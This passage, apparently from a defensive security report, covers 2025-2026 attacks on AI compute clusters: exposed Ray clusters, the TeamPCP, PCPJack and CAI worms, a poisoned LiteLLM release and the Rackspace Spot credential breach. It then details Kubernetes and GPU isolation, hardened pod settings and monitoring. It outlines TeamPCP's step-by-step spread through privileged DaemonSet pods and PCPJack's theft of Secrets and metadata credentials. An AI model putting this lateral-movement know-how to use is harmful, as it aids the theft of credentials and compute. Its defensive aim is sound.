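The change in Ray 2.61 matters most for the clusters that ShadowRay attacked. From that version, a head node without a token will not start unless the operator has deliberately turned authentication off, according to Ray's development documentation. Operators who turn it off get a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code there. Clusters on older versions stay open until their owners upgrade or turn on token authentication.

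The token also has limits that support part of Anyscale's original warning. It never expires, and Ray sends it in plain text unless the operator encrypts the connection, so an eavesdropper on the network could copy it and use it until the operator replaces it. All users of a cluster share the same token, which lets each of them run any code. It therefore keeps strangers out but does not protect one user's models from another user.

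## Worms and stolen credentials in container clusters, 2025 and 2026

The ShadowRay attackers looked only for open Ray clusters. Since late 2025, other criminals have been running worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that attack Ray and several other management services. The worms collect passwords and keys from the machines they enter.

Open clusters attracted cryptocurrency miners long before the worms of 2025 and 2026. In 2018, researchers found that attackers had run miners through a Kubernetes console that Tesla had left open to the internet. Criminals were already competing for machines by 2019, when Trend Micro caught a mining script that deleted other miners. In 2020, Microsoft found miners on clusters whose owners had exposed the dashboard of Kubeflow, a machine-learning toolset. Datadog, a monitoring company, later described a campaign that started miners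 through Docker and then spread automatically to related machines running Docker or Kubernetes. The newer worms work in much the same way, but their developers put more effort into stealing credentials.

### Three worms and the services they attack

*TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) reconstructs a campaign by the group TeamPCP, which the security company Flare recorded in December 2025. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* analyses a worm that the company's researchers found on 28 April 2026. *Захватить Kubernetes и выгнать соседей* (Antipov, 2026) summarises research by the security company Hunt.io on the Cloud AI Infrastructure Attack Framework (CAI).

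| | TeamPCP | PCPJack | CAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seen | Late 2025 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Open services attacked | Docker, Kubernetes, Ray, Redis | Docker, Kubernetes, Ray, Redis, MongoDB | Docker, Kubernetes, Ray, Redis, and the etcd and kubelet components of Kubernetes |
| What it took | Cloud keys, SSH keys, Kubernetes credentials, databases, computing time | Cloud keys, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and Secrets, cryptocurrency wallets, OpenAI and Anthropic keys | Stored secrets, computing time |
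| Machines counted | 185, by Flare, in the Docker part of the campaign | 230, by Hunt.io, used to relay email | Several, by Hunt.io, with no total |

Owners rarely have a good reason to expose these services to the whole internet. A caller to Docker's management interface can start a container with access to the host's entire disk. Programs often store passwords in the databases Redis and MongoDB. An open etcd database can be worse, because it holds the cluster's Secrets, which are unencrypted by default. As with Ray, attackers need no software flaw if the owner hasn't required a login.

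TeamPCP and PCPJack also broke into websites through React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182), a flaw in the React web software that lets an outsider run commands on the server. Morag lists React2Shell under the number of a different flaw, CVE-2025-29927, so an operator who relies on that number could install the wrong update.

### How TeamPCP spread through a cluster

Morag recovered the group's scripts, which show how one open interface could lead to control of a whole cluster:

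1. An infected server downloads lists of internet addresses and checks thousands of them for open Docker or Ray interfaces.
2. When it finds one, it starts a container or submits a job there, which downloads the group's main script.
3. The script installs software for relaying traffic and scanning for more victims, and sets it to restart with the machine.
4. The script looks for a Kubernetes service account token. If it finds one, it uses the token to list the cluster's pods and run the same script in each of them.
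5. It then asks Kubernetes to run a privileged pod on every node, with the node's file system attached.

The last step uses a DaemonSet, which keeps one copy of a pod running on each node. Administrators normally use DaemonSets for tasks such as collecting logs, and TeamPCP named its own "system-monitor". To remove the worm, an administrator has to delete the DaemonSet itself, because the cluster's controllers recreate deleted pods and put a copy on any node that replaces an infected one.

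The fourth and fifth steps depend on the stolen token's permissions. With only the default service account's token, the worm would have controlled one pod but not the nodes. Machine-learning platforms often grant broader permissions, because a program that launches training jobs needs permission to create pods. Even then, an admission controller that rejected privileged pods would have blocked the fifth step.

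Flare's count of 185 servers covers only those compromised through Docker, most of which were running a container with the same recognisable command. Azure hosted 61% of the compromised servers and AWS 36%. *news 3*, a personal news digest by younsl, repeats these percentages but puts the total at 60,000 or more, without saying who counted the servers or how. The campaign may well have reached more than 185 machines.

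Morag found little that was technically new. Other groups had attacked all of these services for years, and TeamPCP had copied much of its code and lightly changed it, probably with help from AI. The group differed from others in how much of the work it automated.

### PCPJack and CAI

PCPJack deletes TeamPCP's programs from the machine, then steals credentials. It also reports to its operator whether it has replaced TeamPCP. SentinelOne first considered that a researcher might have written it to clean up infected servers, but the credential theft and the reports don't fit that explanation. The company suspects that the operator is a former member of TeamPCP, because the targets resemble those of the group's early campaigns, but it has no evidence of the operator's identity.

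On each machine, PCPJack searches settings files, command histories and deleted entries in code repositories for passwords and keys. If it finds a service account token, it tries to run commands in the cluster's other containers. It also requests Secrets directly from the API server. Kubernetes treats running a command in a pod and reading a Secret as separate permissions, so the second method can succeed even when an administrator has blocked the first.

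The worm also requests cloud credentials from Amazon's instance metadata service, which Wiz had used against Hugging Face in 2024. According to SentinelOne, the request fails if the owner enforces the newer version of that service.

The PCPJack worm finds websites to attack in the files of Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive is often used to train language models. Each infected machine works through a different part of the list, so the operator does not have to coordinate them. The worm also scans the internet for open Docker, Redis and Ray services and installs itself on those it finds. It only takes credentials from open Kubernetes and MongoDB services.

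Hunt.io later reported in *PCPJack Hijacked 230 AWS, GCP, and Azure Servers* that the operator had turned 230 infected cloud servers into a hidden network for relaying email. It found source code and records of infected machines in a directory that the operator had left open on a control server. Hunt.io told The Hacker News (2026) that the system tested whether each server could send mail and passed the list on every five minutes. The count therefore covers only servers that could send mail, so the total number of infected machines may be higher.

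Hunt.io first saw CAI's infrastructure on 15 June 2026, and within three weeks its operator had moved from tests to real attacks. CAI queues targets on a central server, then installs a backdoor, a cryptocurrency miner and a program that steals secrets. It deletes TeamPCP's and PCPJack's software. The server's logs recorded attempted break-ins, and payments into the operator's cryptocurrency wallets confirmed that several had worked. Hunt.io also saw signs that the operator had written the code with a language model.

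This rivalry makes it harder for victims to work out what they have lost. Even if an owner finds only CAI on a server, PCPJack's operator could also have copied the server's passwords weeks earlier, and CAI would have deleted the evidence.

### What a LiteLLM gateway holds

A gateway is a program that passes requests from a company's applications to the AI models they use. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that can route requests to many model providers.

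Suppose the insurer from the earlier example has three applications, which draft letters, search old claims and answer staff questions. It buys access to models from two providers. Without a gateway, it may have to store six keys, one for each combination of application and provider. With a gateway, each application sends its requests to a single address, using a key the gateway issued. The gateway checks that key and the application's budget, chooses a model, attaches the insurer's key for the provider and forwards the request.

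The insurer then has only two provider keys to manage, and it can cut off one application without affecting the others. But the gateway now holds both keys and handles all three applications' traffic.

| What the gateway holds | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| Provider keys | Use the models at the insurer's expense, from any computer, until the insurer revokes the keys |
| Keys issued to applications | Send requests that appear to come from the insurer's own applications |
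| Requests and replies | Read or change them for all three applications |
| Routing settings | Send requests to a different model, or to the intruder's own server |
| The pod's token and secrets | Move further into the cluster, as far as the service account's permissions allow |

An intruder who compromises a gateway can control requests to every provider that the company reaches through it. The providers would have little reason to suspect these requests, because they would arrive with valid keys. Control of Replicate's queue would have given an attacker similar power, but only over requests sent to Replicate.

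A thief with a stolen provider key can send requests straight to the provider, bypassing the budget set in the gateway. The insurer therefore also needs a spending limit on its account with each provider.

### Attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft study of attacks on exposed AI workloads, describes intruders exploiting LiteLLM gateways directly. The activity it covers also included collecting credentials, securing lasting access and mining cryptocurrency. Attackers can mine on an ordinary web server too, but they can also steal provider keys from a gateway.

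TeamPCP reached LiteLLM's users by a different route, planting malicious code in Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner, in early 2026. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reports that the code ran before the genuine scan, which then finished as usual. Users saw a normal result while the code sent their secrets to the attackers.

SentinelOne says the Trivy break-in let attackers compromise LiteLLM, presumably through credentials from a system that ran the scanner. According to The Hacker News' *Kubernetes Security*, two malicious LiteLLM releases were available for about 40 minutes in March on PyPI, the public site for Python packages. Their code could collect cloud keys, SSH keys, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords from any system that installed them. Even 40 minutes can be enough to reach many companies, because build systems often install the newest release automatically.

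In August, the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK said that more than 2,100 organisations may have been exposed, based on a dataset it had obtained that was built from about 434,000 of the attackers' files. This estimate is better grounded than one based on download counts, but an organisation's presence in the data does not show that anyone used its credentials.

A company could have protected its gateway from the attacks that Microsoft studied by keeping it on a private network. That would not have kept out the malicious releases, because the company's own systems fetched and installed them. A firewall that allowed outgoing connections only to a short list of addresses could have made it harder for their code to send out what it found.

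### The Rackspace Spot breach

An attacker with a valid credential needs neither an open service nor malware. Rackspace Spot was a cloud service where customers bid for computing capacity in Kubernetes clusters that Rackspace managed. Rackspace said that hundreds of organisations ran production work there, and Cloud Native Now reported that the company had added GPU rental.

Faisal (2026), in *Rackspace Spot Breach Let Hackers Read Customer Kubernetes Secrets*, quotes Rackspace's notice to affected customers. An intruder used leaked credentials to enter parts of the service from about 00:20 to 22:00 UTC on 17 November 2026. The intruder could read Kubernetes Secrets, create pods, and list nodes and storage volumes in some customers' accounts. Rackspace later removed pods that the intruder had started.

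Löw (2026) adds in *Nach Hack* that the intruder may have reached files in storage volumes. On a machine-learning cluster, such files could include training data and checkpoints, although Rackspace has not said that any of the files in this case did.

Rackspace warned that the intruder could have read every Secret in an affected user's clusters, along with that user's access tokens and refresh tokens. A refresh token lasts longer than an access token, and programs use it to get new access tokens when old ones expire. Someone who steals one can keep getting new access tokens until the provider revokes the refresh token itself.

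The company learned of the intrusion from a customer on 18 November. It revoked affected tokens, replaced keys and took the service's management console offline while it secured the system. Full service returned on 21 November. In the meantime, customers could not use the console to manage their clusters or replace credentials. They could still have cancelled an AWS key or a database password with the service that issued it, which mattered more than access to the console if the intruder had copied that credential.

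Four days after restoring the service, Rackspace was preparing to close it. Gonzales (2026), in *Rackspace Spot Shutdown*, reported on 25 November that the service would shut down on 8 December. The company then told all customers, including those it had not yet notified, to treat their tokens and Secrets as possibly compromised. This suggests it could not tell exactly whose credentials the intruder had read. Rackspace has not said how the original credentials leaked, how many customers the breach affected or whether the intruder stole any data.

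The closure also limited what customers could investigate, because they would lose access to any data they had not downloaded by 8 December. A customer who moved to another provider and copied old Secrets into the new cluster would also have copied the stolen passwords, which would still have been valid.

### Why valid credentials are hard to notice

Kubernetes cannot distinguish a customer from an intruder using the customer's stolen token. The API server checks that the token is genuine and that its account has the necessary permission. It then carries out the request and, if logging is on, records it under the customer's name. The intruder does not trigger a failed login or exploit a flaw that a scanner might detect.

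The intruder's actions were also ordinary. Customers of a Kubernetes service start pods all day, and their programs read Secrets whenever they need a password. An alarm for unusual pods would have to pick out a few malicious pods among thousands.

Suppose customers start 2,000 pods a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 20. If an intruder starts five pods and the detector flags four, the security team sees 24 alerts that day instead of 20. The number of false alerts would probably vary by that much anyway, so the team would have to investigate every alert to find the intruder.

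Combining several signs works better than relying on one. A token used from an unfamiliar address to list everything in the cluster and then read dozens of Secrets is much more suspicious than a single new pod. After the breach, Rackspace gave customers an IP address, a range of addresses and the name prefixes of suspicious pods. Customers could search their logs for these traces of the intruder, but another attacker would use different addresses and pod names.

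Wes (2026) argues in *The Container Was Not the Prize. The Token Was* that defenders often look in the wrong place. A container alert goes to the people who run the application, while the evidence of what happened next is in identity system records. Wes recommends tracing an intruder's steps in order, from the first code that ran to the token, the permissions the intruder tested, other parts of the cluster and finally the cloud account. That order suits the worms, which start with code in a container, but the Rackspace intruder started with a credential, so there was no earlier break-in for a container alert to detect.

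Leaked cluster credentials can stay usable for years. *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that GitGuardian researchers used leaked secrets to reach 44 active Kubernetes clusters, 30% of which (about 13) had been exposed for more than two years. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software that detects such leaks, but reaching the clusters is stronger evidence than counting keys that might no longer work. Short-lived credentials would have expired long before the researchers tried them.

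### What the attackers wanted

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-documented motive, because miners leave software on the machine and payments in a wallet. CAI's operator and TeamPCP both mined, though TeamPCP's 15 mining machines did not seem to earn much. TeamPCP had other sources of income. It used servers to relay traffic, and it published stolen data to gain a reputation and pressure victims. One file, from the Vietnamese recruitment site JobsGO, held about 2.3 million records from CVs. SentinelOne reports that TeamPCP also announced a partnership with VECT, a ransomware group, to make money from stolen data.

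PCPJack has no miner, which SentinelOne considers unusual for this kind of attack. The company inferred from the types of credentials the worm collected that its operator was interested in spam, fraud or selling access, and possibly extortion. Hunt.io's discovery of the email network supports the inference about spam. The evidence for extortion is weaker, since it rests on the worm's targeting of databases and workplace programs such as Slack.

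The Rackspace intruder's motive is unknown. One of the suspicious pod prefixes was "glm-", and GLM is also the name of a family of open language models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The intruder may have been running one of these models on customers' machines, but the name alone is weak evidence, and Rackspace has not explained the prefix.

Criminals want to use AI models at other people's expense. PCPJack's operator collected keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges from hijacked access to AI services reached $1 million at some organisations. A thief can use the access or sell it, and the victim may not find out until the bill arrives.

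There is much less evidence that attackers want the models themselves. SentinelOne's detailed list of what PCPJack collects includes passwords, keys and wallets but no model files, and neither Morag nor Antipov describes anyone stealing weights or altering a model's answers. This may be because a provider key is a short piece of text that works at once and is easy to sell, while the insurer's model needs a GPU to run and is useful mainly for answering the insurer's letters, so a thief would struggle to find a buyer. A company with a valuable private model would be a more attractive target.

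TeamPCP could have taken or changed models, since its privileged pods could read and write the files on every node they ran on. The sale of stolen credentials adds another risk, because some may give write access to model storage, and the buyer may have different aims from the thief.

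## Isolating AI workloads

TeamPCP's worm could take over a node only if the cluster let it start a privileged pod. An operator who cannot prevent every break-in can still limit what a hostile job does, first in its container and then on the GPU and in the cluster.

### Restrictions inside the container

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three sets of rules. "Privileged" restricts nothing. "Baseline" blocks known ways of gaining extra privileges but accepts pods with default settings. "Restricted" follows current best practice, and some programs need changes to run under it.

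GOV.UK, the British government's website, uses Restricted for its own programs. Its developer guide *Set security restrictions for your app* (2025) lists the four errors that a pod with default settings triggers:

- **The pod might run as root.** Under Restricted, it has to use another account.
- **It keeps its default capabilities.** Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as sending raw network traffic. Restricted removes all of them and lets a program take back only the one for opening low-numbered network ports.
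- **It can gain privileges after it starts**, for example by running a program that Linux always runs as root.
- **It has no system-call filter.** The container runtime's standard filter blocks kernel operations that ordinary programs rarely need.

These settings use little computing time. The main cost is adapting images that expect to install software or write files as root.

Removing all capabilities would have blocked the raw network access that Wiz used at Replicate. However, Restricted would not have stopped Wiz at SAP, because it allows every user ID except root's, including the Istio proxy's, and doesn't forbid containers in a pod from seeing one another's processes. A platform that relies on a proxy inside the pod needs extra rules for both settings.

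### User namespaces

User namespaces are useful for programs that have to run as root inside their container. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that this feature had become stable in version 1.36, ten years after the first proposal. One line in a pod's specification, `hostUsers: false`, turns it on.

By default, each pod gets its own block of 65,536 user IDs on the node:

ID on the node = start of the pod's block + ID in the container

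If a pod's block of user IDs on the node starts at 131,072, the container's root user (ID 0) is user 131,072 on the node and has no special rights there. An attacker who escapes the container cannot read files that only root or another pod's user may open. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* reports that several flaws rated high or critical did not work against pods with this protection.

User namespaces require Linux 6.3 or later on the node, and every file system the pod uses must support the translation of user IDs. NFS, a common way to share training data between machines, is not on the documentation's list of supported systems, so operators should test it first. The pod also cannot use the node's network, which some training jobs do for speed. *User namespaces graduated stable in Kubernetes 1.36* describes an experimental option in version 1.36 that allows this. Programs that load kernel modules,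 such as GPU driver installers, cannot use user namespaces (Kubernetes, 2025).

User namespaces would not have prevented the NVIDIA Container Toolkit escape, because the toolkit's hook runs as root on the node, outside the pod's namespace. They also give no protection once an attacker controls the kernel. Official US guidance on this subject is out of date, because NIST's container guide (2017) and the NSA and CISA's Kubernetes guide (2022) were both published before user namespaces were stable in Kubernetes.

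### gVisor and Kata Containers

gVisor is an open-source sandbox that places a program called the Sentry between a container and the node's kernel. The Sentry answers the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the kernel. A filter blocks all others, even if an attacker takes over the Sentry.

gVisor does not imitate NVIDIA's driver. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it checks whether each GPU request is of a permitted type, copies the request and forwards it to the real driver on the node. This blocks attacks on driver functions that gVisor does not forward, as well as most attacks on the rest of the kernel. A flaw in a forwarded function still works. If the attacker at NHN Cloud used such a flaw, gVisor would have passed the request on. It also adds no isolation in the GPU's hardware, so it does not prevent bit flips.

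gVisor describes the overhead for GPU work as "negligible" but gives no measurements. That is plausible for the calculations, which run on the GPU itself, but reading files requires many system calls. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds, including half a second of reading, and the sandbox doubles the reading time. The step then takes 5% longer, which would add a day and a half and about $8,000 to the 30-day, $161,000 run in the Ray example. A program that reads the next data while the GPU is busy could avoid most of this delay.

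Compatibility may be a bigger obstacle. The July 2025 documentation in gVisor's *package nvproxy* lists five supported GPU models: the T4, L4, A10G, A100 and H100. gVisor also supports only certain driver versions. It does not yet work with NVIDIA's standard Kubernetes plugin, so clusters outside Google's service may be unable to use gVisor with GPUs.

Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. If the operator assigns a whole GPU to that machine, an attacker who exploits the driver still has to get through the hypervisor, which makes Kata a better defence than gVisor against driver flaws. With this setup, each pod needs extra memory for its own kernel and starts more slowly, and other pods cannot share its GPU. The slower start hardly matters for a training run of several weeks, but it does for a serving pod that starts when a customer's request arrives.

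Sandboxes can have flaws of their own. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed a flaw that allowed escape from OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) lists the flaw with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. NVIDIA advertises that all of OpenShell's isolation layers stay active when a GPU is attached, which is useful but does not make the GPU driver any safer.

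### Dedicated and shared GPUs

An operator can give each tenant a whole GPU or have tenants share one in several ways. Noor and colleagues discuss two NVIDIA features for sharing. MIG partitions the GPU's hardware, and the Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs use a GPU at the same time.

| Arrangement | What tenants share on the GPU | Main remaining danger | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated card | Nothing while the job runs | The job attacks the host through the driver or, on some cards, with bit flips | Unused capacity |
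| MIG | The driver and some counters | Leaks about a neighbour's activity, as in PAGE404 | Fixed partition sizes; only some cards support it, and gVisor does not |
| MPS | Memory and processors | Bit flips; one program's fault can stop the others | Little unused capacity |
| Time-sharing | Memory, with turns on the processors | Bit flips; delays from other tenants | Little unused capacity |

Suppose the insurer serves its 16-gigabyte model from an 80-gigabyte card that costs $3.50 an hour, or about $2,550 a month. A quarter of the card would hold the model and leave 4 gigabytes for processing letters. If the provider charges in proportion, a MIG partition of that size costs about $640 a month. Many companies would accept the kind of leak found in PAGE404 to save about $1,900 a month. Time-sharing with strangers is harder to justify, because a neighbour might be able to corrupt the model.

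Kubernetes 1.37 makes it easier to set particular GPUs aside through device taints, which let an administrator exclude chosen devices from ordinary scheduling. *Kubernetes v1.37* (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, 2026) lists device taints among the features that became stable in August. An administrator could use them to reserve a GPU for one tenant or withdraw one with a suspicious number of memory errors.

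### What confidential computing adds

All these measures assume that the provider's own systems are trustworthy. Confidential computing is designed for cases such as NHN Cloud's, where malware infected the hypervisors:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor does not have.
2. The processor signs a report on the software that started in the machine. This is called attestation.
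3. The customer's key server checks the report. If it matches the expected software, the server releases the key to the encrypted model file.
4. The program decrypts the model inside the protected machine. A GPU with the same feature, such as NVIDIA's H100, exchanges encrypted data with it.

An intruder in the hypervisor can still shut the machine down but can no longer simply copy the weights from its memory. The protection does not help if the customer's own program loads a malicious pickle file, because the file's code runs inside the protected machine. Encrypting traffic to the GPU also takes time, and the provider's staff have fewer ways to diagnose faults. Noor and colleagues therefore treat confidentiality as something operators must trade against speed and price.

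### Rules for what the cluster accepts

Settings in a pod's description protect the cluster only if users cannot leave them out. Kubernetes has a built-in admission controller that enforces one of the three profiles in each namespace. Some of the cluster's own components violate the stricter profiles. For example, a test in the Kubernetes documentation shows that kube-proxy, which directs network traffic, runs in privileged mode and uses the node's files. Administrators therefore have to exempt the system namespaces and stop ordinary users from creating pods there.

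An admission rule can also correct a pod instead of rejecting it. Kyverno, a widely used policy tool, has a ready-made rule called *Apply PSS Restricted Profile* that fills in the settings Restricted requires but does not remove forbidden storage volumes. Kubernetes' own mechanism for rewriting requests became stable in version 1.36, according to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending April 19, 2026* (2026). Automatic correction spares researchers from learning the settings, but a program may then fail because of a restriction its author did not write.

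An intruder with administrator rights could delete admission rules stored in the cluster. Kubernetes 1.37 has a beta feature that loads these rules from files on the control plane's disk instead. Sharma and colleagues explain that rules loaded this way apply as soon as the API server starts and can protect the other admission rules from changes. An intruder who has stolen only an administrator's token cannot edit those files through the API.

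### Roles, networks and identities

A training program seldom needs to give Kubernetes commands, so its pod can usually run without a token for the API server. Monitoring tools need some access, and administrators used to give them the overly powerful node proxy permission. Kubernetes 1.36 replaces it with narrower permissions for individual kubelet functions, according to Techzine's *Kubernetes v1.36 enhances security and AI support*. Administrators still have to rewrite their existing roles to benefit.

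When an administrator turns on encryption for Kubernetes Secrets, existing Secrets stay unencrypted until something rewrites them. Kubernetes 1.37 includes a stable tool that does this.

The safest starting point for the network is a policy that blocks all traffic to and from training pods. The administrator then permits the connections each job needs, such as to storage and to the job's other pods. Standard Kubernetes policies identify outside services by IP address, but a cloud storage service may use many changing addresses, which makes them hard to list in a policy. A gateway outside the pod or a private connection to the storage service avoids this problem. If SAP had allowed customers' pods to reach only the services they needed, getting past the proxy would have been much less useful.

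Pods also should not be able to reach the node's own credentials. Limiting how many network hops the metadata service's responses can travel would have blocked the route Wiz used at Hugging Face. The limit does not stop a pod on the node's network, however, because that pod is the same number of hops from the service as the node. Administrators therefore also have to forbid host networking.

Programs inside the cluster still have to prove their identity to one another. Pod certificates, stable since Kubernetes 1.37, give each pod a private key and a certificate, which a controller renews automatically. A log server could then accept requests only from named programs instead of from anything on the network. Unlike Ray's shared token, a stolen certificate expires, but malicious code can use the pod's identity for as long as it runs in the pod.

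The interfaces that control the cluster should not be reachable from the internet. GPUStack, which manages groups of GPUs, had a flaw that gave anyone administrator rights if a reverse proxy (a program that passes on outside requests) ran on the same machine. Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) reported in November that CISA had added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Suriq, which sells security monitoring, advises operators to install version 2.2.2, then revoke unfamiliar API keys and replace cloud secrets, because updating does not remove keys that an intruder has already created. Keeping the control interfaces on a private network would have kept out strangers on the internet. However, this requires engineers and build systems to connect through a protected route, and it does not stop an attacker who is already inside.

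### Tightening a training pod line by line

The insurer's engineer might start with a description like this, written to avoid permission errors:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: letter-training
spec:
  hostNetwork: true
  hostIPC: true
  serviceAccountName: ml-admin
  containers:
  - name: trainer
    image: registry.example/trainer:latest
    securityContext:
      privileged: true
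      runAsUser: 0
    env:
    - name: STORAGE_KEY
      value: "long-lived-key"
    resources:
      limits:
        nvidia.com/gpu: 1
    volumeMounts:
    - name: node-disk
      mountPath: /data
  volumes:
  - name: node-disk
    hostPath:
      path: /
```

Anyone who takes over this program controls the node. The table explains each change and shows whether the Restricted profile would require it.

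| Original | Replacement | Effect | Required by Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `privileged: true` | Line removed | The program loses direct access to the node's devices. It still gets its GPU through the resource request. | Yes |
| `runAsUser: 0` | An ordinary user ID | Mistakes in file permissions expose less. | Yes |
| Default capabilities | Drop all; forbid gaining privileges | The program cannot capture raw traffic or become root later. | Yes |
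| No system-call filter | The runtime's standard filter | Fewer kernel flaws are within reach. | Yes |
| `hostNetwork: true` | Line removed | The pod gets its own address, so network policies can apply to it. | Yes |
| `hostIPC: true` | A private memory volume | Training processes can exchange data without sharing memory with programs on the node. | Yes |
| The node's whole disk | A temporary scratch volume | The program cannot read or change the node's files. | Yes |
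| No user namespace | `hostUsers: false` | An escaped program has few rights on the node. | No |
| `ml-admin` and its token | A separate account without an API token | The program cannot command the cluster. | No |
| A permanent storage key | A one-hour token that the storage service accepts | A stolen credential soon expires. | No |
| The tag `latest` | The image's hash | Moving the tag no longer changes the code. | No |

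The result is longer but gives the program much less power:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: letter-training
  namespace: training
spec:
  hostUsers: false
  serviceAccountName: letter-trainer
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 10001
    fsGroup: 10001
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: trainer
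    image: registry.example/trainer@sha256:<image hash>
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    resources:
      limits:
        nvidia.com/gpu: 1
    volumeMounts:
    - name: scratch
      mountPath: /data
    - name: shared-memory
      mountPath: /dev/shm
    - name: storage-token
      mountPath: /var/run/storage
      readOnly: true
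  volumes:
  - name: scratch
    emptyDir: {}
  - name: shared-memory
    emptyDir:
      medium: Memory
  - name: storage-token
    projected:
      sources:
      - serviceAccountToken:
          audience: storage.example
          expirationSeconds: 3600
          path: token
```

The insurer needs its own admission rules to enforce the last four changes in the table. The storage service must also limit the `letter-trainer` account to read-only access to letters and read-write access to models. A compromised program could still misuse those rights and send requests to the GPU driver.

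### KubeGuard and automated hardening

Writing such rules by hand is slow, and administrators may not know what each program needs. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose rules based on what programs have done. It collects records of requests to the API server, network connections and activity inside containers, and condenses them by up to 99.96%. It then uses a series of prompts to have the model compare the records with the existing settings. The model writes new settings, and a person decides whether to apply them.

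The researchers tested KubeGuard with GPT-4o on two demonstration online shops. Precision is the share of the model's changes that were correct, and recall is the share of the necessary changes that it made. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a new role | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Write a new network policy | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.935 |
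| Tighten a role | 1.00 | 0.914 | 0.953 |
| Tighten a network policy | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.961 |
| Tighten a program's deployment settings | 0.975 | 0.894 | 0.929 |

When tightening roles, the model removed no permissions that the programs used but left about 9% of the excess ones, mostly in supporting services such as databases. With a single prompt instead of the series, GPT-4o's F1 score for writing network policies fell to 0.750. Llama-3.1-8B, which a company can run on its own machines without sending its logs elsewhere, scored 0.793 on that task with the full series. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

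The method's main problem is that KubeGuard uses a program's recorded behaviour to determine what the program needs, and a better model would not solve this. If the insurer's training job did not crash during logging, the logs would not show the permissions it uses to recover, and the new rules might block its next recovery. An operator could reduce this risk by recording a full training run that includes a deliberate restart from a checkpoint. An intruder active during logging could also make malicious connections look necessary. The shops did not include any machine-learning jobs.

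GrassHopper updates firewall rules as containers move between virtual machines. Bouras and colleagues report that, in its developers' tests, the tool reduced the network attack surface between those machines by 78% to 99% without a noticeable loss of speed.

### Updating drivers during a long training run

Isolation depends on drivers and toolkits that need regular security fixes, but an operator generally cannot replace a GPU driver while a program is using it. A job that runs for weeks therefore has to stop:

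1. The operator prevents new pods from starting on the nodes.
2. The training program writes a checkpoint and exits.
3. The operator updates the driver, the Container Toolkit and, if necessary, the kernel.
4. A short test job confirms that the GPUs work.
5. The training program resumes from the checkpoint.

Suppose this takes 45 minutes for the 64-GPU run described earlier. Renting the GPUs for that time costs $168, or 0.1% of the cost of the 30-day run. The run uses eight nodes with eight GPUs each. Updating all the nodes together stops the job once, while updating them one by one could stop it eight times. The operator also has to update the template for new nodes, or the cluster may later add machines with the old driver.

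Waiting for the run to finish to patch could do much more harm than interrupting it, since Wiz published working instructions for the Container Toolkit attack only two days after NVIDIA's bulletin.

gVisor can complicate an urgent update, because it accepts only driver versions that it recognises. Operators can force it to treat a new driver like an older one, but gVisor does not support this. On its own operating system for containers, Google Cloud provides a default driver version that receives security fixes.

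Two features in Kubernetes 1.37 may make interruptions easier to handle. Gang scheduling, now in beta, starts a group of pods only when there is room for all of them, so a restarted job does not occupy some GPUs while it waits for others. An early test feature can save a whole pod and restore it later. Sharma and colleagues do not mention GPU memory when describing it, so the training program's own checkpoints remain the safer choice.

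### Monitoring, and a flaw in NVIDIA's monitoring tool

Some attacks show up in ordinary performance figures. An operator can find hidden miners, such as those of ShadowRay 2.0, by comparing the memory in use on each GPU with the jobs Kubernetes has assigned to it. Other signs are a sudden increase in time per training step, a rise in corrected memory errors and a new privileged pod in the audit log. Operators should send these records to another machine promptly.

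Many operators monitor GPUs with NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes each GPU's temperature, workload, memory use and errors over the network. The exporter's debugging pages did not require a login, so an outsider could open many long-running requests to them until the exporter ran out of memory and crashed. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-47483*, 2026).

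Researchers at the company Lava found the flaw, according to *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026). In four scans between March and May 2026, they found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter to the internet and together reported over 12,000 GPUs. About 500 of these servers also exposed the debugging pages. The researchers first suspected that operators had misconfigured the servers, but then saw the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official container.

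NVIDIA published its bulletin and fixes on 28 July, but the flaw attracted wider attention only in October. It affects exporter versions up to 4.8.2, according to NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2306*. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) recorded no known exploitation on the day of the bulletin.

Lava warned that the flaw might disrupt AI workloads, but its clearest effect is to leave operators without information about their GPUs. An attacker could crash the exporter before starting a miner, so operators should set an alarm for missing data as well as for unusual values. The flaw does not let an attacker change a model. Even if a server doesn't have the debugging pages, strangers can see which GPUs it has and how busy they are.

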